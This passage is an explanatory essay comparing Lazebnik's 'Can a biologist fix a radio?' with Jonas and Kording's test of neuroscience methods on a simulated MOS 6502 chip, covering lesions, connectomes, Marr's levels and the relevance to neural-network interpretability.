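# Could a biologist fix a radio, or a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Two tests of neuroscience methods and their use in AI interpretability

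## What it means to test a method on a system already understood

Yuri Lazebnik (2002) and Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) asked whether the methods scientists use on living things could explain a machine that people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik, a cell biologist, imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio with the techniques they use on cells. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording carried out a similar test by applying standard neuroscience analyses to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari 2600 game console. They judged that the results fell well short of a satisfying explanation of the chip. The question now also matters to researchers who try to explain artificial neural networks by examining their internals.

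Both works address the problem that nobody knows the right answer for a brain or a cell. Suppose a laboratory records from a thousand neurons, runs an analysis and concludes that a certain region computes the direction of movement. If the conclusion is wrong, the plots can still look clean, other laboratories that use the same analysis may well reproduce them, and no independent description of the region exists to check them against. A conclusion that is true but explains very little is probably even harder to catch. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which scientists cannot test their algorithms without the data, and cannot tell whether the data will be useful without tested algorithms. He was writing about a period when American funding programmes were pushing towards recordings of a million neurons at once, though nobody could yet fully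 explain how a fruit fly's brain turns what the fly sees into what it does.

One remedy is to try the method on a system with known ground truth, meaning that the correct answer is available independently of the method. Lazebnik credits the idea to his high school mathematics teacher, who recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Machines are good candidates because their designers can say what each part is for.

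Jonas and Kording accept that a method could fail on a chip and work on a brain, or the reverse, but they point out that many of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and in simulation an experimenter can read or alter any part of it. So if a method fails on the chip, scarce or noisy data can't explain the failure, though a poor fit between the method and this particular kind of machine still could.

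Artificial neural networks fall between the two cases. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on that sum. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does its task well, and no programmer decides what a given unit will do. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers can read every unit and switch any of them off, which is the kind of access Jonas and Kording had to the chip. But like neuroscientists, they usually have no designer's diagram to check their answers against. Jonas and Kording noted the parallel in 2017, when they wrote that a true understanding even of these human-engineered systems remained elusive.

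### What the standard methods infer

Neurons signal to each other largely through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most of the methods discussed here record spikes, interfere with the cells that produce them, or map the connections they travel along.

In a lesion study, an experimenter disables a part and observes what stops working. If an animal loses an ability, the experimenter infers that the part is necessary for it. Jonas and Kording cite H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system, as a single cell whose destruction can markedly affect behaviour. But knowing that a part is necessary doesn't show what it does. It may do the job in question, or it may supply something that this job and many others depend on, as a power cord does in a radio. Lesions in brains are even harder to interpret because other regions can take over from damaged ones.

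A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against some property of the input or output. In the best-known example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that fire most when a bar of light lies at a particular angle and less as the bar turns away from it. A cell can show such a curve because it represents the angle or helps to compute it, which is what researchers usually infer. It can also show one because it is upstream or downstream of the computation, or because its activity merely happens to vary with the angle.

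Correlations between cells measure how much they tend to be active together, and researchers use them to infer which cells share an input or act as a group. Elad Schneidman and colleagues reported in 2006 that pairs of cells in the retina were only weakly correlated, while larger groups fired in coordinated patterns far more often than independent cells would. This is good evidence that the cells coordinate, but it doesn't show what the coordination is about.

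A connectome is the complete list of a system's parts and their connections; for a chip, engineers call the equivalent a netlist. Researchers hope to work out what a system does from its wiring. In 2013 Shin-ya Takemura and colleagues traced the connections in part of a fly's visual system and used the map to propose a circuit for detecting motion. But a wiring map doesn't show what each cell does with the signals it receives. This is simple and known for a transistor, but it is neither for most neurons.

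Three further methods work on many units at once. Researchers examine the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of a small region, for rhythms. Granger causality tests statistically whether the past values of one signal improve predictions of another, which, despite the name, does not establish that one causes the other. Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many units as a few underlying signals, which researchers hope correspond to something the system uses.

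### How a simple processor works

A processor works through a list of instructions in memory, each of which begins with a short pattern of bits (binary digits, 0 or 1). It fetches each instruction in turn, decodes it, and carries it out by changing something, such as the contents of a memory location or a register. A register is a small store inside the chip that typically holds one byte, or eight bits.

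On the 6502, for instance, the byte 01100101 is an instruction to add. The first three bits and the last two together select addition, and the middle three specify that the number will come from a memory address given in the next byte. The decoder turns this pattern into electrical signals that enable some parts of the chip and disable others. This sends the byte from memory and the contents of a register called the accumulator to the arithmetic logic unit (ALU). The ALU adds them, along with any carry from an earlier addition, and the total goes back into the accumulator. A later instruction may copy it to memory. Everything a game such as Donkey Kong puts on the screen comes from this cycle, repeated hundreds of thousands of times a second.

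Inside the ALU, addition proceeds by columns, much as it does on paper. The circuit for a single column is a one-bit adder. It takes one bit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, and it produces a sum bit and a carry for the column to its left. The three incoming bits can form eight patterns, but the output depends only on how many of them are 1, so the complete truth table fits in four rows:

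| Incoming bits (A, B, carry in) | Carry out | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit's inputs and outputs satisfy A + B + carry in = 2 × carry out + sum. A wider adder is a row of these circuits, with each carry out feeding the next carry in. *Reverse-engineering the 8086's Arithmetic/Logic Unit from die photos* (2020) describes a sixteen-bit adder built from sixteen of them, and the 6502, which works in bytes, needs eight. When 5 (0101) and 3 (0011) are added, the rightmost column is 1 + 1, which gives 0 and carries 1. The second column is 0 + 1 plus the carry, and the third is 1 + 0 plus the carry, so each also gives 0 and carries 1. The fourth has only the carry and gives 1, so the answer is 1000, or 8.

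A one-bit adder is in turn made of logic gates, which are circuits whose output depends by a fixed rule on one or more input bits. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Nine NAND gates are enough to make the adder in the table, though real designs usually mix several kinds of gate.

The gates are made of transistors. *The 6502 CPU's overflow flag explained at the silicon level* (Shirriff, 2013) shows how the chip makes a NAND gate out of three. Two of them act as switches, placed one after the other between the output and the ground, and each closes when its input is 1. The third is a pull-up, which holds the output at 1 as long as nothing connects it to the ground. The output drops to 0 only when both inputs are 1, because both switches are then closed. The 6502 has 3,510 switching transistors and 1,018 pull-ups.

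Shirriff's account of the ALU's overflow flag shows what a finished explanation of a few transistors looks like. When a program treats bytes as signed numbers, a byte can hold values from −128 to 127. Adding 80 and 80 then produces a bit pattern that reads as −96, and the chip sets the overflow flag to mark the error. It computes the flag from the top bit of each number and the carry into the top bit. Shirriff traces this rule through gates and transistors to the coloured strips in a photograph of the silicon. The flag needs only seven transistors of its own because it also uses the outputs of two gates that the ALU already has for other purposes. A full account of one transistor in those shared gates would therefore read something like "one of the switches in the NAND gate for the top bit, which serves the overflow flag and other operations of the ALU". This description refers to no game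 and gives the transistor no single purpose. Shirriff also knew what to look for because he began with the formula for overflow, an advantage that a neuroscientist facing unfamiliar tissue lacks.

Jonas and Kording hoped their analyses would at least point towards this explanation, which runs from the instruction cycle down to the ALU, adder, gate and transistor. They chose it partly because it is uncontroversial; most computer science undergraduates learn it.

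### What would count as understanding

Lazebnik's standard is repair. He imagines biologists cataloguing every component of a radio and its connections, then asks whether this information would help anyone fix it. It is easy to see whether a repair worked, but repair is a rough measure of understanding. Lazebnik allows that his biologists might succeed by replacing a visibly burnt part, which takes very little understanding of radios.

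Under a stricter standard, a scientist understands a part of the brain once she can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic component. Jonas and Kording mention engineers who pursue this for sensory systems and memory. The adder example suggests that this standard has a limit too. A list of every possible input to an eight-bit adder, with the correct output for each, would have 131,072 rows and would replace the circuit perfectly, but somebody could compile it by brute force without noticing that the circuit carries digits from one column to the next.

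David Marr, who studied vision, proposed a standard that requires describing a system at several levels. The familiar version, from his 1982 book *Vision*, has three: the problem the system solves (computational), the procedure it uses to solve it (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementation). *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had listed four "nearly independent" levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before anyone builds them in hardware.

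The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* briefly describe Marr's stock example, a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum. The algorithmic level is the rule of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors.

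The 6502 shows why the lowest level is not enough by itself. The chip can add in binary or decimal mode, and a program can switch between them. Given the patterns 10011001 and 00000001, it returns 10011010 in binary mode, because 153 + 1 = 154. In decimal mode it returns 00000000 and a carry, because the first pattern stands for 99 and 99 + 1 = 100. A person with a perfect record of every voltage would still have to work out what the patterns stood for. According to a lecture slide on Marr's ideas, *David Marr’s Concept of a Computational Theory*, understanding computers in general requires concepts such as data structures and application programs, as well as the transistors and their connections.

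Jonas and Kording say they ultimately want to understand the brain at all three levels. Their test of the chip focuses on the narrower question of how small circuit elements give rise to computation, which they take to be the usual concern of systems neuroscience. That makes registers and adders central. An account of the chip could fully meet this standard without explaining how the program for Donkey Kong works.

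### A thought experiment and a computer experiment

The radio and the chip are quite different as evidence, though people often mention them together. Lazebnik's essay is a thought experiment about molecular biology. The broken radio was real, but no team of biologists tried to fix it. Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, described what he expected his own profession to do. A reader who knows the field can judge whether the portrait is fair. The essay can make a weakness vivid and plausible, and Lazebnik proposes a cure, a formal and quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits. But the essay cannot establish how often the weakness occurs or how much damage it does.

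The chip study is about neuroscience, and Jonas and Kording actually ran the analyses. They simulated the processor transistor by transistor while it started up three games, and their expectations did not affect the numerical results. But they set no numerical threshold for "understanding", so they had to judge whether each result came close to the textbook account. A critic who thinks they chose the wrong analysis, or applied it badly, can run a better one on the same simulated chip.

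## The radio essay and earlier stories about computers

When Yuri Lazebnik became an assistant professor, other laboratories were finding new components of apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, almost every week. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, published in *Cancer Cell*, he recalls fearing that nothing would be left for him to discover. An older colleague, David Papermaster, reassured him by describing how biological fields usually develop. At first a few scientists work slowly on a question that outsiders find esoteric. Then an unexpected finding suggests that scientists can dissect the process with existing tools and that the work may lead to a drug. Many more researchers and much more money enter the field, which produces clear models that seem to explain everything. Later the models fail, as do most of the hoped-for drugs, while thousands of papers continue to appear,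 many of them contradictory. Lazebnik named the result David's paradox: "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study".

By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis. More than 23,000 papers had appeared on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53, yet Lazebnik thought its function had only become more mysterious. The biologist Joe Gall suggested to him that stagnation might simply last until something new turns up. Scientists had studied cell death in the 19th century and then dropped the subject, and a century later it came back with about 60,000 studies in a decade. But Lazebnik saw the same pattern in whole fields and in work on individual proteins, and he suspected a common flaw in how biologists approach problems. His evidence for this is thin, because he offers no measure of understanding and counts of papers can't show that it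 fell.

To look for the flaw, he took his teacher's advice and chose an old broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It has about a hundred components, which he compares to the number of molecules in a reasonably complex signal transduction pathway. Such a pathway is a chain of molecules through which a cell converts one kind of signal into another, much as a radio converts electromagnetic waves into sound. His imaginary biologists know only that the radio is a box that should play music.

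The biologists begin by raising money to buy many identical working radios. They open them and sort the parts into families by shape, colour and number of legs. Some change the colours of the parts and report slight distortions that only a trained ear can hear. Their reports lead to many publications and a lively debate. Others make more progress by removing parts one at a time, or by shooting radios at close range with metal particles and looking for the damaged part in those that malfunction. Geneticists do something similar when they mutate genes at random and search the abnormal animals for the gene responsible.

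A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose removal silences the radio. The wire is the only link between the other parts and a long, extendable metal object, so the object is named the Most Important Component (MIC). A graduate student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, shows that the radio can play without the MIC, and names the graphite object the Really Important Component (RIC). The two camps argue as evidence accumulates that some radios need the MIC and other, apparently identical ones need the RIC. Eventually somebody finds a switch whose position determines which component a radio needs, and the switch is named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

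The two objects are evidently antennas for different wavebands, and the switch selects the band. All the experimental results in the story are correct, but the word "important" is misleading. It makes necessity sound like a property of the component, when each antenna is necessary only in one position of the switch. Finding the switch settles the dispute, but nobody in the story can yet say what an antenna does. Other teams crush radios and record which parts stay together on a fragment, which they take as evidence that those parts interact. Others cut the connections, one at a time and in combination. The biologists end up with a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal.

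### Burnt parts and mistuned parts

According to Lazebnik, the catalogue is enough to repair a radio with a burnt part. If a cylindrical part is red in working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, a biologist can replace it with a red one, and the radio will probably play again. He thinks successes like this explain why pharmaceutical companies look for "targets", single molecules whose malfunction is supposedly the sole cause of a disease.

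But his radio also has tunable components, and so, he says, do all living cells. If several of them are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will show it. Lazebnik doesn't go into the electronics, but a standard circuit makes the point clear. A radio can select a station with a coil and a capacitor, which together respond most strongly at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With a coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor set to 127 picofarads, this is about 1,000 kHz, a frequency in the AM band. If someone turns the capacitor's adjusting screw until C is 20 per cent higher, it falls to about 910 kHz. The capacitor is intact and has the right neighbours, but the radio no longer picks up the station.

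Removing parts won't reveal this fault, because the radio loses the station without its capacitor whether or not the capacitor was well adjusted. If only one part were out of tune, a biologist could fix the radio by replacing each part in turn with one from a working radio. When several are out of tune, replacing any one of them leaves the others wrong and the radio stays silent. Five adjustable parts with twenty settings each have 3.2 million combinations. Lazebnik compares his biologists' chances to those of a monkey typing a Burns poem.

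He allows that this may be too pessimistic, and for some faults it probably is, because the search is hopeless only if partial success makes no audible difference. If the radio crackled a little louder whenever one part came closer to its proper setting, someone who had never heard of frequency could turn the screws one after another until the music came back.

### A language for cells

An engineer or a trained repairman could almost certainly fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference between them and biologists to language. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else. They write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control the cell viability", a claim that is hard to contradict with any measurement. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so every engineer trained in electronics reads it the same way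 and can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. It gives each capacitor's capacitance and leaves out its colour. For the mistuned circuit above, an engineer could read L and C off the diagram, calculate a frequency of 1,000 kHz, measure 910 kHz and know that something had shifted.

The diagram is a language, but it also records what somebody already knows about a particular radio. Lazebnik's essay prints the diagram of a different radio because the one for his own had gone missing, and he jokes in a caption that this is partly why his radio is still broken. The joke points to a real gap in the argument, because biologists with a perfect notation would still have to find out what to write in it. Lazebnik argues that a formal description helps them find out. Biochemists compared measured rates and concentrations with calculated values, and a discrepancy could lead them to a missing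 enzyme. He doubts that biologists studying a signalling pathway even know what to measure without calculated values.

It is also unclear whether engineers owe their success to quantitative reasoning. Mattiussi (2013), in *Can an Engineer Fix an Immune System?*, sides with Lazebnik but describes engineers' work rather differently, using an actual case of electronic troubleshooting. In the crucial phases, engineers look for a mechanistic explanation of how the system functions, and they find it largely by qualitative reasoning. Biologists can reason the same way, but unlike engineers, they can't rely on someone having designed the system for a function.

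A formal, quantitative description can still explain nothing if nobody can follow it, as with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a cell. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which starts from the radio and the microprocessor, addresses this problem by treating reverse engineering as faithful summary. Someone who has reverse engineered a system should be able to compress its description into a few bits, and storing a simulation of the whole system doesn't count.

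Lazebnik hoped for a biological counterpart to BASIC, a programming language that was poor for complex problems but good at making beginners comfortable with computers. Progress was slow. Faeder (2011), in *Toward a comprehensive language for biological systems*, thought rule-based modelling, in which researchers write general rules for how molecules interact, had become a powerful way to describe networks inside cells. But he expected comprehensive models, which must also cover the space inside a cell and whole populations of cells, to need richer languages. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, credits Lazebnik's call with ultimately leading to ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that biologists use to label molecular data. This gives the essay too much credit, since the best known of them, the Gene Ontology, came out two years earlier. A shared vocabulary also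 defines terms but doesn't supply the quantities Lazebnik wanted.

*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) asks whether a tinnitus researcher could fix a radio, and repeats Lazebnik's case for a language that everyone in a field understands the same way.

### From a simple system to a complex one

Lazebnik expected biologists to object that cells are too different from machines, or too complex, for an engineer's approach. He calls the first objection the "urea syndrome". Two hundred years ago, scientists assumed that only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, and they were shocked when a chemist made urea from inorganic ones. Lazebnik complains that people who say cells are fundamentally different usually don't specify how.

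On complexity he makes two points. One is that how complex a thing seems depends on how well the observer understands it, since the inside of a radio would overwhelm an average biologist and be an open book to an engineer. The other is that an approach which works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a more complex one. Jonas and Kording depend on similar reasoning when they move from a chip to a brain, so it is worth setting out:

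1. The method fails on the simple system.
2. The complex system presents the method with at least the same difficulties.
3. So the method will probably fail on the complex system too.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A method may rely on something that only the complex system has, so "simple" and "complex" need not correspond to easy and hard. A thermometer, for example, works very well on a jar of air but is useless for studying three molecules of gas, because temperature summarises the average behaviour of a huge number of molecules.

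The second premise is clearly true for some of the methods in Lazebnik's story. A radio with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 triples, so biologists with enough time could remove every pair and perhaps every triple. A program of 10,000 instructions has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. The computer scientist Luca Cardelli's *Can a systems biologist fix a Tamagotchi?* (2010), named after a toy electronic pet, uses software to criticise the biological practice of deleting every gene in turn. Cardelli wrote that nobody in software engineering had seriously proposed removing each instruction from a program to see what breaks, and that removing pairs or triplets might teach slightly more but immediately becomes unfeasible. His first claim exaggerates a little, because programmers do delete statements automatically in mutation testing. But they do this to check whether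 their tests would catch an error, and they already know what the program is for.

The second premise looks doubtful when the method is comparison. The plant biologist Sophien Kamoun makes this case in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (2017), where aliens with unlimited funding study phones. They measure every component, signal and user response, and write mathematical models that describe all of it perfectly, but they still can't work out why the keyboard letters run QWERTY. Then an alien called Karla Darwin, who has landed in multicultural London, collects many phones and notices that some have AZERTY keyboards. She finds that the layout depends on the user's language. When she swaps people's keyboards, they type gibberish at first, then recover but type more slowly. Finally, she finds old typewriters in an antique shop and concludes that modern keyboards descend from an extinct form.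 Kamoun argues that organisms also carry leftovers of their history, so biologists should compare populations rather than take apart a single model.

Kamoun's example is a good counterexample to the idea of a single scale of difficulty, since comparing many identical radios would reveal no history. But it doesn't support the methods that Lazebnik mocked, because Kamoun's aliens already know how the phone works and are puzzled by how it came to be that way.

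Kamoun also argues that fixing a system takes less understanding than Lazebnik supposed. Programmers write apps without knowing a phone's electronics, and biologists can now edit a genome in a similar way. The comparison makes the biologists' task look a little too easy, because phone makers publish documentation for programmers and nobody has written any for the genome. Kamoun instead relies on evolutionary comparisons for educated guesses. In one successful project that Michael describes, researchers used a synthetic genetic circuit to change the shape of a plant's root system in a predictable way. This result could also support Lazebnik's view, since the researchers designed the circuit much as an engineer would.

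In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2012) deliberately takes the position criticized as the "urea syndrome". He questions whether anyone can understand a brain or mind by decomposing it, and concludes that cognitive science must stop assuming that reverse engineering will work on complex cognitive systems. On this view, Lazebnik's engineers would do no better with a brain than his biologists do.

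The first premise also needs support, because Lazebnik wrote the biologists' results himself. A story can still refute a general claim with one coherent counterexample, and the mistuned radio challenges the claim that a full catalogue of parts, connections and removals must amount to understanding. But Lazebnik also chose the methods his biologists use. They look, remove, cut and crush, but none of them puts a voltmeter on the circuit or feeds it a test signal. They also start out knowing less than most physiologists would. According to *Asking Biological Questions of Physical Systems* (2018), reverse engineering an amplifier is very easy for someone who knows where the power connections are and what voltages they need. Without that knowledge, the tester can easily destroy the device while checking which wires are inputs and which supply power.

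One real experiment reverses the roles in Lazebnik's story. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, describes the experiment from the point of view of an electrical engineer who moved into microbiology. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell built hardware that could evolve by changing the connections between electronic components and keeping the versions that performed best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, and ruled out capacitors to prevent trivial solutions. Half of the runs came within 1 per cent of the target frequency, but the circuits looked like no known oscillator and failed to oscillate in simulation. They also stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, or even a nearby soldering iron. The engineers had the formal language that Lazebnik recommends, but it didn't help them. According to Schultz, they fell back on unplugging components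 at random, like the biologists in the essay.

The engineers eventually worked out that the evolved circuit was a radio. One long track on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the regular wave came from a computer close by. Once they thought of a radio, they quickly found all its parts. This is a single case, but it suggests that Lazebnik gave the notation too much credit. The engineers had to guess correctly what kind of thing they were looking at before they could use what they knew about circuits.

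### Neuroscientists with a computer

Joshua Brown, who trained in engineering, neuroscience and psychology, wrote a version of the story for brain research. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a group of neuroscientists come across a computer and try to find out how it works. Unlike the biologists with the radio, they measure its activity while it runs.

One of them puts an EEG cap, which records voltages from the scalp, on the motherboard. She finds high-frequency activity at the disk controller when the computer uses its hard disk, and around the processor when it calculates. Others build a camera that records the heat from each part. They report that the processor is active during word processing, speech recognition and games, but later decide that the network is what matters. Opening a file, for example, involves the processor, the memory, the disk controller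 and the disk. They also discover a "resting network" in idle computers, which occasionally move data between memory and disk and check their temperature. When they compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they find weaker connectivity between processor and controller in the broken ones, and can use this to diagnose other machines.

That diagnosis is useful, as Brown intends. He says that Lazebnik's argument should not be used to disparage biology, which has produced many drugs. But people can spot a broken controller, or replace a burnt part, without knowing what either does.

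A neurophysiologist then lowers a fine electrode into the processor. He finds a spot that responds, somewhat unreliably, to certain numbers, and concludes from this and similar spots nearby that the region represents numbers. The electrode is actually on a path that carries one bit of a number in the computer's internal format. If whole numbers are written with four bits, the bit that stands for 4 is on for 4 to 7 and 12 to 15, and off for the rest. An accurate plot of its activity could still mislead, because it would look like the response of a cell with two preferred ranges. Recordings of the neighbouring bits might well suggest binary notation, but probably only to someone who already had the idea of place value.

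Finally, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She selects the few with a specific video problem, finds that their damage overlaps on the video card, and concludes that the card must be necessary for video. *Puzzles in modern biology. I. Male sterility, failure reveals design* (2016) defends this kind of inference with the example of someone who has never seen a car. If they cut a wire and the brakes fail, that shows the wire has to do with braking.

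In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory objected to working out what a part does from what happens without it. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio may start to howl, but this doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. What remains is a different machine, in which every other part works under changed conditions. Gregory still thought it broadly correct that different parts of the brain do different things. He said he had already raised the objection in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence.

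Brown concludes from his tale that neuroscience badly needs a shared mechanistic and computational framework, comparable to circuit theory in engineering, to explain how the elements of the brain work together to produce behaviour. He also argues that experimenters must understand the models, since many already exist but do little good if experimenters don't know what the models predict. He wants all neuroscientists to learn some modelling, as they learn anatomy, and to design experiments that could prove a specific mechanism wrong. He says he does not mean the tale to show that the brain is a computer.

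Lazebnik asks for a better notation and Brown for better hypotheses, and the evolved radio fits Brown's request more closely. But Brown's tale can't show that a shared framework would deliver what he hopes. The neuroscientists in it never try one, and the comparison with engineering omits that engineers developed circuit theory for devices they were building themselves.

Brown cites Matteo Carandini's *From circuits to behavior* (2012) for the opening of his story. Papers by Bartlett Mel (2000) and Shimon Marom and colleagues (2009) are also forerunners of the chip study. Jonas and Kording write that the thought experiment had come up intermittently in the literature, and they present their simulated processor as a concrete implementation of it.

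## Wiring and damage: the first half of the chip experiment

Jonas and Kording used an existing map of the 6502, made by Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman for their Visual6502 project so that people could study and preserve an early processor. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) explains that the chip's designers laid it out by hand on drafting boards and left no digital version. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the paper designs are long gone too, so the team had to recover the circuit from actual chips.

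They stripped off the casing with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface through a microscope. Then they stripped the chip down to its bottom layer and photographed that. From these pictures they traced the outline of every feature in each layer. A computer could then find the transistors and their connections by checking which outlines overlap. For example, a transistor sits wherever a gate wire crosses a conducting strip of silicon. The team counted eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught each one as they worked.

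The photographs showed all 3,510 switching transistors but not the layer that distinguishes the pull-ups, so the team inferred those from the surrounding circuit. There is good evidence that they got the circuit right. James (2014) reports in the notes to *Sim2600*, the team's Atari simulator, that a version of the model loaded into a reprogrammable chip ran well in the original processor sockets of an Atari and of Commodore computers.

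### Three games and no player

*Sim2600* simulates the Atari's processor and graphics chip transistor by transistor. At each half-cycle of the clock, it works out which transistors are on and which wires carry a 1. Even the optimised version that Jonas and Kording used ran only about 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with about 1.2 million for the processor in a real Atari. Simulating ten seconds of game time therefore took more than three hours.

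They had four games available and used three, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating each as a "behaviour" of the chip. The fourth, Asteroids, never drew anything because, as James explains, it waits for somebody to press the console's Reset switch. They simulated ten seconds of each of the three games, which gave more than 250 frames (complete screen images) per game. Nobody played, partly because the simulator was too slow and partly because nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the joystick and switches. The chip's behaviour in this study is therefore what the three programs do after the console is turned on, without any input from a player.

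Jonas and Kording chose games as a "naturalistic" behaviour instead of writing short programs that exercise one operation at a time. They point out that biologists can't load custom code into an animal. The choice makes the comparison with neuroscience fairer but the lesion results much harder to interpret.

### What the wiring revealed

Two years before the chip study appeared, the same researchers had published a program that sorts the cells in a connectome into types. As Jonas and Kording (2015) explain in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, it assumes that every cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance between them. In the version they spell out, the chance of a connection at distance d is

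p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ)).

Here μ is the distance at which the chance is halfway between its upper and lower limits, and λ sets how gradually it falls. Each pair of types has its own μ and λ, so cells of one type might connect only to near neighbours of a second type but to cells of a third type at any distance. The lower limit, p_min, allows for errors in the data. The program tries many ways of dividing the cells into types, without fixing the number of types, and looks for divisions that make the observed wiring probable.

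The program does this fairly well. When it sorted 950 mouse retina cells that anatomists had already classified, its groups broadly matched the main classes, although it found fewer types than the 71 on the anatomists' most detailed list. For that test it also used the depth of the cells and their connections.

Jonas and Kording applied the program to the region of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. They treated each transistor as a cell with three terminals: a gate, which turns it on and off, and the two ends of the switch, which they called C1 and C2. One of the resulting groups contained the "clocked" transistors, which hold a bit. Two others contained transistors with one end connected to ground. Most of these serve as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Other groups control the ALU and the traffic between the registers and a data bus, a set of wires that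 several parts of the chip share.

In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this as a success, because the program had found types "recognizable to computer architects". In the chip study, they reproduced the result, called it "superficially impressive" and said it brought them nowhere near understanding how the processor works. Both judgements are reasonable, because they had raised the standard. The earlier work aimed only to sort transistors into sensible groups. Explaining the processor also requires showing how those groups combine to store or add numbers.

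The sorting also depended on existing knowledge of the chip, because the program doesn't name its groups and Jonas and Kording used the chip's schematics to work out what each one does. Two of the groups are inverters that differ in whether C1 or C2 connects to the ground, but the reconstruction of the chip could not tell these two ends of a transistor apart electrically. The split may therefore come from how the ends were labelled rather than from how the circuit works. A researcher without the schematics might take the groups for two kinds of cell and spend a long time looking for the difference.

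The word "type" can also mislead. Retinal cells of different types usually differ in shape and chemistry as well as in their connections, and in 2015 Jonas and Kording wrote that they expected cell types to have a discrete biological basis. But the chip's 3,510 switching transistors all belong to one physical type (the pull-ups are another). A transistor counts as an inverter only because of where the designers put it. If they had placed a second switch in series with it, the same transistor would have been part of a NAND gate. Someone who took the program's groups to be physical types would be roughly right about the retina but wrong about the chip, and could not detect the mistake from the program's output.

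Wiring maps are still useful. Jonas and Kording stress that they could not have simulated the processor or run their other experiments without the netlist. But the simulation also relied on knowing how transistors behave, and neuroscientists do not yet have equivalent knowledge of most neurons. Some recent projects collect more than the wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes a map of a cubic millimetre of brain that combines the wiring with the cells' responses to images, and reports that connections can identify cell types that are hard to tell apart by shape. If such maps one day supported a perfect simulation of a brain, neuroscientists would be roughly where Jonas and Kording were with the chip. They would have a working copy but would still have to explain how it works.

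### Breaking one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording next damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. They describe this as removing the transistor, but their methods section gives a different procedure. They forced the transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. The difference matters, as the NAND gate shows. Its output drops to 0 only when two switches, one for each input, are both closed:

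| Inputs (A, B) | Intact gate | A's switch held on | A's switch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A's switch is always on, the gate gives a wrong answer only when A is 0 and the other input is 1. If the switch is missing, the gate gives a wrong answer only when both inputs are 1. Either way, the damaged gate is right for three of the four input combinations, and the fault has no effect unless a program produces the fourth and uses the result.

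It is also hard to say which kind of brain damage this resembles. A transistor that is stuck on conducts all the time, a little like a cell under constant stimulation. But in the study, a spike is a transistor's switch from off to on, so a stuck transistor never spikes.

Jonas and Kording counted a game as lost if the console did not get far enough to draw the first frame. Their results were as follows:

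| Games lost | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |

These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the netlist. The error was already in the preprint that Jonas and Kording posted in May 2016, which has the same four numbers, and it doesn't affect the argument. In almost nine out of ten cases, damaging a transistor stopped either every game or none.

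### The Donkey Kong transistor

The remaining cases look more interesting, especially the 186 transistors whose damage stopped only one of the three games from starting. Jonas and Kording suggest, deadpan, that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor. On Julia Galef's podcast *Rationally Speaking*, Jonas imagined a neuroscientist deciding that one of these transistors gives Mario his aggressive impulse to fight the ape.

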